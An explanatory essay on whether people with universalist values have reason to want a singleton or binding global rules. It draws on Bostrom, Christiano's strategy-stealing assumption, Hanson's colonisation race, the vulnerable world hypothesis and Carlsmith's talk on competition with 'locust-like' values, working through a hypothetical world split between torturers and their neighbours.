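# Do universalist values give reason to seek a singleton or global enforcement?

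## What are universalist values, and what is a singleton?

People with universalist values care about what happens everywhere, whoever controls the place, while people with parochial values care only about their own life, group or territory. A safe territory of one's own can fully satisfy parochial values but may leave universalist values badly unsatisfied. This raises the question of whether people with universalist values have reason to want a singleton, or whether they do better when power stays spread among many actors. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority at the top of the world order, such as a world government.

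In a hypothetical world, two groups each hold half of the land and half of everything else worth having, and neither can take anything from the other. One group, the torturers, torture animals in their half. The other group, the neighbours, do not, and nothing that happens across the border ever reaches them, not even noise, disease or stray animals. Some of the neighbours don't mind the torture, but others mind it a great deal.

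The neighbours who shrug have parochial values, at least about animals. They may have banned torture at home and enforce the ban strictly, but they don't care what happens across the border. The neighbours who mind have universalist values. They object to torture on either side of the border, for reasons unrelated to their own safety or the size of their half. An extra tenth of the land would help them only to the extent that it put animals out of the torturers' reach.

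The definition covers any value holder, meaning a person, group, state or artificial agent that acts on a given set of values. Universalist values need not be kind, since a sect that wants animals tortured in every country has them too. Parochial values need not be selfish, since a soldier who dies for his village may care about nothing beyond it. Most people presumably have a mixture, giving some weight to distant places and much more to near ones. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL*, an essay on cooperation with far-off agents, describes a stronger notion called "universe-wide values". Someone holds these if, for them, a large enough effect on regions beyond our physical reach would outweigh all the effects closer to home. The neighbours who mind don't need values this strong, because they only have to care about the other half.

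### Scope, acceptance and impartiality

Moral philosophers use the word "universal" in several senses, which are easily confused. Simon Caney's *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) distinguishes universalism of scope, on which some values apply to all persons, from universalism of justification, on which some values can be justified to all persons in terms they would accept. A moral outlook can be universal in scope without being universal in justification. Someone may think that morality comes from her own tradition and have no hope of persuading outsiders, yet still hold that everybody has rights. Human rights are the usual example of values that are universal in scope. Charles Beitz, whom Caney quotes, counts them as universal because everyone may claim them, whether or not everyone accepts them.

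The economist Amartya Sen (1999) takes the same view of democracy in *Democracy as a Universal Value*. He argues that calling democracy a universal value means only that people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable. He grants that democracy is neither practised everywhere nor uniformly accepted, but he rejects some critics' claim that the lack of unanimity proves it is not a universal value, because he thinks universal consent is the wrong test.

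In the divided world, the neighbours who mind the torture care about both halves, but only their own half accepts their view. Enforcement becomes an issue because the torturers reject that view. If they came to accept it, there would be little left to enforce. Some philosophers build a kind of acceptance into morality. T. M. Scanlon holds that correct principles are those no one can reasonably reject, and Jürgen Habermas looks to what free and equal people would agree on in an ideal discussion. But both accounts concern the consent of reasonable or idealised people, so a principle can pass either test while actual torturers unreasonably reject it and go on torturing.

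Caney's "scope" is close to the idea of universalist values but not identical to it. Scope concerns whom a value binds, which can differ from what its holder cares about. Someone may believe that the duty not to torture binds torturers as much as anyone, yet give no weight to whether they keep it. Some values of universal scope also require leaving other people alone. Caney cites Michael Walzer's "reiterative universalism", which affirms every nation's right to govern itself by its own values. Someone who gives great weight to that right everywhere has a universalist reason *against* intervening in other nations. So the definition alone doesn't imply that universalists will want to impose anything.

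Impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests no matter whose they are, is separate from universalism. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare for all sentient beings, is both universalist and impartial. A mother who gives some weight to every child on earth, but a hundred times as much to her own, is universalist but partial. A judge who treats all citizens alike but ignores foreigners is impartial among citizens but not universalist. The neighbours don't need to be impartial to want the torture to stop, but how much they should give up or risk to stop it depends heavily on how much weight they give to others' interests.

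### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member.

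Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. He even allows for a singleton with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as one agency.

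In his account, a shared moral code could become a singleton without any central power at the start. The code requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it, and if monitoring and enforcement are feasible, outsiders are worse off than followers, so self-interest leads them to join. The code may then spread to everyone, but it creates a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

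A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents who pursue their own ends, much as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might operate so unobtrusively that its inhabitants rarely noticed it.

A world government, meaning a political authority over all states, is therefore one of many possible forms of singleton, but not every world government would be one. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole earth that nearby independent space colonies could threaten. By the same reasoning, a world government that could not stop a large member from seceding would lack the first of the two powers. He describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, but neither came close to meeting his definition of a singleton.

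A binding global rule is much narrower than a singleton. Someone enforces it on everyone, including those who never agreed to it, whereas a treaty binds only its signatories. In the divided world, a ban on animal torture that held in both halves would be a binding global rule even if the torturers kept their land, their laws and their taxes. One prohibition does not coordinate a whole society, so the rule alone falls well short of Bostrom's test for a moral code. But whoever can enforce the ban against the strongest group that wants to break it already has much of the power that Bostrom's definition describes.

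According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they could be good, bad or neutral. He writes that a singleton could prevent arms races and similar disasters, but that a bad one could ruin a whole civilization. A singleton could end the torture in the divided world, but one run by the torturers could equally well spread it to the other half.

What people most often fear here is value lock-in or power concentration. Value lock-in means that the values governing the future can no longer be changed. Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable", which would be one route to lock-in. Power concentration means that one person or a small group gains decisive power, for instance through a technological lead that no one else can close. Either can occur without the other. A universal moral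 code could permanently fix the world's values with nobody in charge, and a dictator could hold all power and leave it to an heir with quite different values.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The alternative to a singleton is distributed power, in which many independent value holders each control part of the world's resources. Its appeal depends partly on whether a value holder can count on keeping its share, meaning the fraction of all resources it controls. If the most ruthless holders always outgrow the rest, distributed power lasts only until they take over. According to the strategy-stealing assumption, this need not happen, because any value holder can keep its share by copying its rivals' ways of gaining influence.

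The name comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that humans do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and that humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources end up going to things that humans like. This follows only if every strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future has an analogue that a similarly sized group of humans could use to capture a similar amount of "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. This matters to Christiano because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The simplest case is money. An AI that works for humans can make the same investments as one that doesn't, and the humans receive the profits.

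The 99% figure rests on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, players each choose an action and then receive nonnegative shares that add up to 1. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the environment. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares, so no player has an advantage because of who they are. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is, as long as the coalition knows the other players' policy.

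For the proof, let k be 100, so that the majority has at least 99% of the players. It divides into 99 teams, each as large as the opposing coalition, with perhaps a few players left over. Each team independently chooses its actions as the opponents do, so by symmetry it can expect the same share as they can. These 100 equal shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so the opponents get at most 1% and the majority gets at least 99%. The teams don't have to coordinate with one another, so the majority doesn't need to be better organised than the minority. The same argument with k equal to 2 covers the divided world, where the neighbours copy the torturers' policy once and can expect to keep at least half.

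Smaller coalitions have no such guarantee. Taylor constructs a game in which each player picks one of many options and only those who picked the most popular option are rewarded. A majority that secretly agrees on a random option takes nearly everything, because the others can only guess which one it chose. Christiano makes the general point that a majority can steal strategies from a minority but not the other way around. Taylor also raises a practical difficulty. Good ways of gaining resources depend on one's position, so it isn't obvious what it means to copy the policy of somebody in a different position.

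Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, but treats it as an approximation good enough to act on. In a later talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a utilitarian competing with an agent that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything that agent does until the very end, when one of them makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. In another of his cases, copying fails entirely because the competitor has locust-like values, which favour only the fastest possible expansion and consumption of resources. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and no one who wanted the galaxy for anything, even for paperclips, could copy that without destroying what they came for. Whether burning galaxies would give locusts an edge depends on the physics of space colonization, and Carlsmith says he is no expert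 in it.

Even if the assumption holds perfectly, the torturers in the divided world keep their half, the neighbours keep theirs, and the animals are no better off. The payoffs in Taylor's game are shares, and they don't depend on what a player does with a share after winning it. Wei Dai made a related point in the comments under Christiano's post. He distinguished the claim that people can keep a similar amount of influence from the claim that keeping it leads to an acceptable outcome, and suggested giving the two claims separate names. Christiano's list of possible failures includes "meddling preferences", which he describes as "I care what you do with your part of the universe". The neighbours who mind the torture have preferences of this kind, and a guaranteed half doesn't satisfy those preferences.

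Christiano adds that a large coalition of humans would not have to rely on copying in practice, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. The neighbours don't have a majority, because they have half the world and some of their own people are indifferent.

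## Why might a secure share of the world not be enough?

We can calculate what a secure share leaves out. Suppose a value holder controls a share s of the world's resources and other people control the rest. A unit of resources is worth 1 to the holder when the holder controls it, and e when someone else does. The holder judges both numbers by its own values, so e depends on how well the others' choices happen to serve those values. The whole world is then worth s + (1 − s)e to the holder. It would be worth 1 under the holder's complete control, so the gain from complete control is (1 − s)(1 − e).

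The model is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. They describe a holder with 30% of the world's resources.

| What others do with their resources, by the holder's lights | e | Value of the world | Gain from complete control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as much good as the holder would do | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Nothing of any value | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Serious harm | −2 | −1.1 | 2.1 |

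A holder with parochial values that wants as much as possible for itself would gain 0.7 from complete control in every row, because it doesn't care what others do with their resources. Compared with that holder, a universalist would gain a tenth as much when others do nearly as well as it would, and three times as much when they do serious harm. So universalist values can either weaken or strengthen the wish for control.

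A doctor who wants children everywhere to survive malaria has little reason to rule countries whose governments want the same thing, because bed nets work just as well when someone else hands them out. Shared values can even be a reason to distribute power widely, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* lists among the strategic implications of moral public goods.

The neighbours who object to the torture are in the opposite position. With e at −2, a holder of 30% of the world would judge the world as a whole worse than no world at all, however well it ran its own territory. It would need more than two thirds of all resources for the total to be positive.

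### What a rule can do without conquest

The holder can also improve the total by changing what others do with their resources. Suppose a binding global rule only stops the harm, so the others keep their 70% and use it in ways the holder finds worthless but harmless. This raises e from −2 to 0 and the value of the world from −1.1 to 0.3. That gain of 1.4 is two thirds of the 2.1 that complete control would bring. To gain as much by acquiring resources, the holder would have to increase its share of the world from 30% to about 77%.

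The two-thirds figure doesn't depend on the size of the holder's share. For any negative e, a rule that raises e to 0 achieves −e/(1 − e) of the gain from complete control. This fraction is a third when e starts at −0.5 and nine tenths when it starts at −9. So the worse other people behave, the larger the fraction of the gain a simple ban can achieve, leaving a smaller fraction for conquest to add.

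These figures assume that everyone obeys the rule and that enforcing it takes no resources. If the rule stopped only half the harm, e would rise to −1 and the holder would get a third of the gain from complete control. A separate design problem is whether anyone can build an enforcer strong enough for one such rule but too weak to do much else.

### How bad are other people's choices likely to be?

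The value of e depends on how far other people's values overlap with the holder's, and broad agreement may not be enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether the long-run future is likely to go well, imagines two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. They would still have to agree on what wellbeing is and which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. The essay argues that if there are no objective moral facts, there is no reason to expect them to agree on these questions. Each might then see almost no value in the other's vast, happy civilisation. Two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods could have the same problem.

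Carlsmith describes a related worry in *Can goodness compete?*. Two things that usually go together, such as power and joy, may stop going together once agents optimise hard for only one of them. Then e would fall over time as others became better at getting what they want. He is unsure how large this effect would be. For example, any mind sophisticated enough to model itself might be conscious, in which case even a world of ruthless competitors would contain a lot of consciousness.

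In other cases, groups can accommodate each other's values with little sacrifice. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and other people who care mainly about wisdom. A society of beings who were both blissful and wise would almost fully satisfy both groups, so if each group built such a society, neither would have much reason to want the other's territory.

These arguments are mostly about whether e is close to 1 or close to 0. Differences of taste alone don't push e far below zero, because a rival who fills a galaxy with the wrong kind of happiness wastes the galaxy without hurting anyone. The reason to seek control is strongest when e is very negative, which requires something like cruelty, or indifference to creatures that get hurt along the way.

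### Adding up goods, preventing suffering and forbidding wrongs

The model puts good and bad outcomes on a single scale, so one can make up for the other. This suits someone who adds up good things worldwide, such as a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible. For her, a fertile valley that its owners leave empty is a loss, because happy people could have lived there. She may want control of the valley even though nobody is doing harm there, and a ban on torture would not make up for the loss. But she can also accept a distant atrocity if enough good happens elsewhere.

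Her desire for more resources depends on whether value keeps growing in proportion to them, as it does in the model. For many people it probably doesn't. Forethought imagines a future in which people with fairly ordinary ideas of utopia get the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians gets all the other reachable galaxies. A single galaxy gives the first group nearly everything it could want, so the formula would greatly overstate its gain from taking the rest.

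Someone who cares *only* about preventing suffering needs a different formula. Her own territory is worth at most zero to her, when it contains no suffering. If her share is s and each unit of other people's resources produces an amount h of suffering, the world is worth −(1 − s)h to her. Complete control would raise this to zero, but so would a ban on harm that everyone obeyed, and she would then have no reason to want anyone else's land. Such a ban may do nothing for the utilitarian with the empty valley.

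Most people who worry about suffering also value good things, though they may weigh bad things far more heavily. An average can then be misleading. Suppose that others use 99% of their resources nearly as well as the holder would, at 0.9 a unit, and use the remaining 1% in a way that counts as −100 a unit. The average e is about −0.11, because the harm from that 1% outweighs all the good that the others do. If a rule stopped only the harmful use, e would rise to about 0.89. The rule alone would give a holder with 30% of the world about nine tenths of the gain from complete control, and the others could keep using 99% of their resources as before.

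Forethought also considers views that cap the total value of good things but not the total badness of bad things, and that tally the two separately. In a very large world, the total value of good things eventually reaches its cap while the total badness keeps growing. On such a view, Forethought expects the future to be worse than nothing if people devote even a small but meaningful fraction of future resources to carrying out threats.

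A third sort of universalist demands that some wrong occur nowhere. By this standard, one instance of the wrong is as bad as a million, so ending 99% of torture achieves nothing. Distributed power then looks bad. If a hundred independent rulers each have a 1% chance of allowing the wrong, the chance that none of them does is only about 37%. A rule that binds everyone would help only if it never failed. That would require more control than any government has ever had, since no state has enforced even its law against murder that well. But I doubt many people take the demand literally. Someone who says that slavery must exist nowhere will normally agree that ten slaves are better than ten million, which makes her view much closer to that of people who want to prevent as much suffering as they can.

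This demand also differs from an absolute duty not to commit the wrong oneself, though the two are easy to confuse. A pacifist may believe that she must never kill, even to stop other people from killing. Her duty gives her no reason to seek enforcement, and it may rule out the only methods that would work.

### Why copying rivals doesn't solve the problem

Taylor's theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* assumes that payoffs are never negative and always add up to 1. Universalist payoffs may have neither property. If two holders each have half of the world, and each values its own half at 1 per unit and the other's conduct at −2 per unit, each gets a total payoff of −0.5.

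This alone doesn't change how anyone should compete. If e is a fixed number below 1, and the total stock of resources is fixed too, then the value of the world to a holder rises steadily with its share. It will rank outcomes exactly as a greedy parochial holder would, and Taylor's proof still protects the share of a large enough coalition. (The protection has limits even then. A commenter under her post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total.)

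Copying becomes less reliable when people can change e without changing anyone's share. The torturers can stop torturing and keep all their land, or torture twice as many animals on the same land. Either choice matters greatly to the neighbours, but there is no reason to expect it to change the torturers' payoff by an equal and opposite amount. The payoffs no longer have a fixed sum, so a theorem about dividing a fixed total doesn't apply to them.

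Lukas Finnveden classified most of Christiano's eleven possible failures in a comment under Christiano's post. He attributed some of them to influence being easier to gather when pursuing certain goals. For instance, it may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals that are easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals.

Other failures arise because the real world isn't zero-sum. People can threaten to destroy value to gain bargaining power, and a group that wants others to have less may try to shrink the total. Small groups can also free-ride while larger ones provide public goods, such as keeping the risk of extinction low.

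Finnveden attributes the rest to people caring about more than long-term influence. For example, they want to stay alive and to keep in touch with the rest of the world without going insane. His classification leaves out two of Christiano's items: value drift between generations and some complications about simulated civilisations.

Universalist values make the problem of threats especially serious. Christiano describes a world where 99% of agents share one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% may threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority can't do the same. A threat against a universalist can work without putting the whole world at risk. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Bob can't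 make the same threat, because Alice wouldn't mind.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have half of the world, and Alice threatens to make animals suffer in her half unless Bob gives her his. Bob values his own half at 1 a unit. He values hers at 0 a unit if she leaves animals alone and −2 if she carries out her threat, which would lower his total from 0.5 to −0.5. He would do better to give her his entire half, which would leave him at 0 if she kept her word. If he cared only about his own half, he could ignore her. He might also protect himself by refusing on principle ever to give in, but that only works if Alice believes him, and if she doesn't, the animals suffer. So caring about what happens elsewhere can make a share less secure as well as less satisfying.

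Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. This would be a strong reason to want a rule against such threats. But Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be both stable and acceptable to all sides, and it admits that it has not studied the issue in depth.

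A universalist may also be unable to copy a rival because she objects to the rival's methods. In the divided world, if farms that torture animals were more productive than farms that don't, the neighbours would have to choose between falling behind and torturing animals themselves. Carlsmith lists this among the ways strategy-stealing could fail, since the most competitive strategy might involve a lot of suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Wei Dai suggested in a comment on Christiano's post that a rival might even create suffering on purpose so that nobody else could bear to copy its strategy. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

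Christiano accepts in his post that the assumption would probably fail if people had strong scruples about how they gain resources, unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects the effect to be small because he thinks most people's short-term preferences are compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves, but he says he isn't confident.

Carlsmith treats sadists as a separate problem because they aren't necessarily competitive. Neighbours whose own share is secure might still want the torture stopped.

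### Does wanting an outcome justify enforcing it?

One can accept all of this and still deny that anyone should enforce anything. The gain from complete control measures how much a holder of the values would like to have control if getting it did no harm and it worked as intended. To have a reason to seek it, the holder must also expect the attempt to succeed, to do more good than harm, and to work better than persuasion or payment. Carlsmith warns that people love top-down control when they imagine it done perfectly, but that the control they actually get may leave them worse off. He compares suppressing dangerous rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Even so, he concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like values.

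A *right* to enforce is even harder to derive from the model. Suppose the torturers are universalists too, and regard every untortured animal as an insult to their god. They might set e at −2 for the neighbours' half, and by the formula their wish to take it over would be just as strong. If everyone had a right to enforce their values wherever they judged e to be negative, both sides would have a right to invade. So a right to enforce can't rest only on how much the enforcer wants the result.

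The case for intervening might rest on the animals. If they have a claim not to be tortured, the neighbours can act on their behalf, much as a passer-by may stop a beating in the street without owning the street. This argument applies only where there are victims. It gives nobody a right to seize an empty valley because its owners refuse to fill it with happy people, even though a utilitarian might care about the valley as much as about the torture. So it supports raising e from −2 to 0 much better than it supports raising e from 0 to 1. The torturers presumably deny that animals have this claim, so the argument won't persuade them, but it doesn't give both sides the same permission to intervene.

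Some resistance to enforcement comes from universalist values themselves. In his series on otherness and control, Carlsmith stresses that our own values include pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards people whose values differ from ours. To include this in the model, suppose the holder dislikes overriding other people enough that each unit it takes from them is worth 0.5 to it instead of 1. If it starts with a 30% share, taking everything would leave it 0.28 worse off when e is 0.9, but 1.75 better off when e is −2. A moderately tolerant universalist would therefore leave people alone when they were doing well, but would still want to stop the torture.

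*Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper on governing the far future, defends tolerance through institutions. It argues that democratic institutions can keep supplying public goods, correcting errors and accommodating "reasonable pluralism", and that adapting them is wiser than inventing radically new ones. It criticises two recent longtermist proposals because they sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice.

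In the divided world, a lot depends on what counts as "reasonable". A liberal state lets its citizens worship as they like but prosecutes them for assault, whether or not they agreed to the law. The neighbours think torturing animals is like assault, while the torturers think it is more like worship. A legislature or court could settle the matter within one country, but the two halves of the divided world share neither.

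A common authority would be risky for the neighbours too. Forethought points out that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. The neighbours who object to the torture are a minority, so if they created a world legislature to ban it, they might lose that vote and later have something they value highly banned.

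## Which harms can only be prevented by rules that bind everyone?

Sharing an authority with the torturers would be risky for the neighbours, so they need to know which harms it could prevent that a treaty or a strong border could not. Bostrom lists four problems that may have no solution as long as many independent powers share the top level of the world order.

One such harm is an arms race. Each side builds weapons because the other does, and both have wasted the money even if no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers are competing for. Bostrom also worries about extreme inequality, where a state, an elite or a single person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take nearly everything. The winner might become a singleton anyway, but he points out that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the gains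 more equally. The last harm is evolution in an unwelcome direction, because whatever reproduces fastest becomes common, whether or not people value it. A singleton could change what reproduces fastest, for example by limiting how many copies of itself a digital mind may make.

Parochial people have reason to fear most of these harms too. The neighbours who are indifferent to torture still don't want to be bombed. The waste of a distant galaxy is different, because it matters only to people who care what happens there.

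### How a race could burn the galaxies

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled the race to colonise space to find out what a long-past wave of alien colonists would have left behind, and whether it would look like the apparently lifeless sky we see.

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Nothing travels faster than light. Nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Each colony decides how long to grow, how fast and tough to make its seeds, and how far to send them. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

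Suppose a colony grows until it has R resources to spend on seeds, each seed costs C, and only one seed in A survives the flight. The colony launches R/C seeds and can expect R/(CA) of them to survive. If that number were 2 at the front, a colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still expect at least one to survive. Its descendants would pull ahead, and colonies that kept to the old schedule would no longer be at the front. This pressure to launch earlier disappears only when the expected number of survivors falls to 1, so at a stable front an average of one seed per colony survives to found another.

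A colony that launches a million seeds expects only one to survive. If the danger per unit of distance is constant, a million seeds that are twice as tough can replace a trillion plain ones, as can a thousand that are four times as tough. But colonists at the front use the resources this saves to go faster, because otherwise faster lineages would overtake them.

No colony stops alone, because doing so would save only its own oasis. A colony that keeps its oasis for gardens and music launches fewer seeds, or launches them later, so other colonists take the oases ahead and the front moves on at the same speed. After many generations, the colonists at the front all descend from ancestors who made no such choice, and Hanson expects them to value mainly whatever keeps them there.

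Colonists in a hurry use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects that pay off slowly, which might include collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the trunks mostly untouched. A lot could remain for anyone more patient. But the colonists left behind would probably share their ancestors' values and rush after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson says that slower waves of colonists with different values might follow, but he hardly models them.

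Bostrom cites the model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton. But the model also assumes that no one can enforce property rights in distant oases, and such rights might stop the race without a singleton. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce them against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A singleton would have the same difficulty with seeds that had already left, so it would have to bind everyone before the first launch or build the rule into the seeds. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

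### Rivals who would sign a treaty and rivals who wouldn't

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two colonisers could split 100 galaxies peacefully and get 50 each. If both race, they burn 40 galaxies and end up with 30 each. If only one races, it gets 70, the other gets 10, and 20 are burned. Each gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would rather have 50 than 30. An agreement that punished cheats would leave both better off, so both have reason to sign it. It would need to bind only those who had signed.

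Carlsmith calls such cases "negative sum dynamics" and counts arms races among them. Everybody involved would prefer a different outcome, so nobody has to be overpowered. He admits that coordination is difficult in practice, but he is optimistic that it will solve many of these problems, partly because better technology may help people make commitments that others can trust.

Locust-like values make agreement much harder. A coloniser that needs galaxies for paperclips will agree not to burn them, but a locust won't. Carlsmith compares cooperating with a locust to cooperating with a leopard, which will not cooperate in return. He adds that an arms treaty might also fail if locusts like building weapons. A locust might still accept a border if fighting over it would slow its expansion, but it would burn everything on its own side, which a universalist objects to.

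This distinction sorts Bostrom's four problems fairly well. Agreement could in principle end an arms race between powers that would rather spend the money on something else. It could also prevent extreme inequality if people agreed before anyone knew who would take the lead, but someone who already has a decisive lead has little reason to sign. Evolutionary problems are harder still to solve by agreement, because whoever is reproducing fastest may not want to slow down.

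The colonisation race could start as a problem that voluntary agreement can solve and become one that it can't. At first, most colonists might want galaxies as a means to something else and would gladly agree to go slower. If Hanson is right about selection, their distant descendants at the front would want speed for its own sake. A voluntary agreement would then have to be made early, while people still wanted one.

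An agreement that everyone wants can also fail to happen. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives the example of the Cold War, when both superpowers knew that an accident or a crisis could destroy them. Getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and, by his estimate, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. So even where an agreement would be enough to prevent a harm, someone may have to enforce it.

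The torturers in the divided world have what they want, so a mutual ban would make them worse off. The torture is therefore not a negative-sum problem. The neighbours would have to offer the torturers something in return for stopping, or force them to stop.

### When one person is enough

Bostrom's paper is mainly about inventions, which he compares to balls drawn from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

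His main example is an alternative history in which the physicist Leo Szilard realises in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban physics research, but students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government might try to confiscate all the glass, but some would remain. Sooner or later, people would start destroying cities out of hatred, greed or curiosity.

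Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

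Bostrom calls the few who want destruction the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to it in the easy-bomb case, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Punishment doesn't deter them, and he estimates that persuading half of them to give up the aim might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need hundreds of users to devastate civilisation or only one.

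Ordinary motives can cause devastation too. Two states that would both prefer peace might go to war if a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever struck first. In other cases, billions of people might each do something slightly harmful. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of them. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2%, this would prevent disaster only when the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

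These last two cases resemble Carlsmith's negative-sum competition, because nearly everyone would be better off under an enforced rule. The apocalyptic residual resembles the locusts, because its members don't want the rule. Bostrom also describes accidents, such as an experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. If well-coordinated people would have misjudged the danger and gone ahead with the experiment, a world authority would probably have done the same.

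To stop the apocalyptic residual, states would need to catch almost everyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can demand an explanation or dispatch a drone or a police unit. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

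If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, everyone's safety would depend on the state with the weakest policing. Bostrom argues that the rest of the world would have grounds for complaint against a state that refused to adopt intensive policing, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. He therefore thinks some vulnerabilities call for both intensive policing and strong global governance. Policing at home would not prevent one state from launching a first strike on another, and he suggests that stronger control over citizens may even make wars worse, since governments can use it to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

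Bostrom thinks a clear warning might come only hours or days ahead, too late to start on a global enforcement system that would take many years to build. He considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby, but concedes that this could make oppression more likely.

The case depends on a hypothesis that he regards as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also says that he isn't weighing all the arguments for and against surveillance and world governance. He mentions that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

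Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports only the policing needed to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the global governance needed to prevent failures of cooperation that could devastate civilisation. Neither requires a power to spread anyone's moral views. The neighbours couldn't use this argument to ban torture in the other half of their world, where the torturers approve of it and it threatens nobody else's survival. The argument also doesn't require the enforcer to be fair or legitimate. Bostrom acknowledges that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be sufficient as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

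### What constraining locusts would involve

Carlsmith tentatively supports limits on competition. He thinks a world of completely unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this risk is reason enough not to simply let it happen. The limits could include a ban on creating agents with locust-like values, or restrictions on space colonization, reproduction, technological growth and the build-up of military power.

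He isn't sure such limits are possible. The enforcers would have to foresee conflicts inside their own system as well as threats from outside, and keep their values from drifting in bad directions without stopping people from learning or changing their minds. There might also be no clear group of locusts to exclude. Agents usually want power or growth as a means to something else, but they can come to want it for its own sake, and that may help them compete. An audience member suggested that the first locusts would probably be "half-locusts". Carlsmith replied that the same considerations would apply to a gradual drift towards such values. If so, the enforcers would have to keep resisting a tendency that might also appear among themselves.

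The limits might also do more harm than the competition. Carlsmith fears totalitarian control, stagnation, incompetence and sameness. He compares the enforcers to guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. By the end of the talk he regretted the word "locust", because it suggests a pest, and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be less biasing. The wording could matter a great deal in a law, since it would be easy to apply "locust" to any fast-growing rival.

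He also asks how bad a locust world would be. It would need advanced technology and probably a great deal of intelligence, and it might contain a changing variety of strategies, like an ecosystem, rather than endless copies of the same thing. He suggests that someone might view it much as they view nature today, as a mix of good and bad. This comparison would not reassure a person who thinks wild animals mostly suffer.

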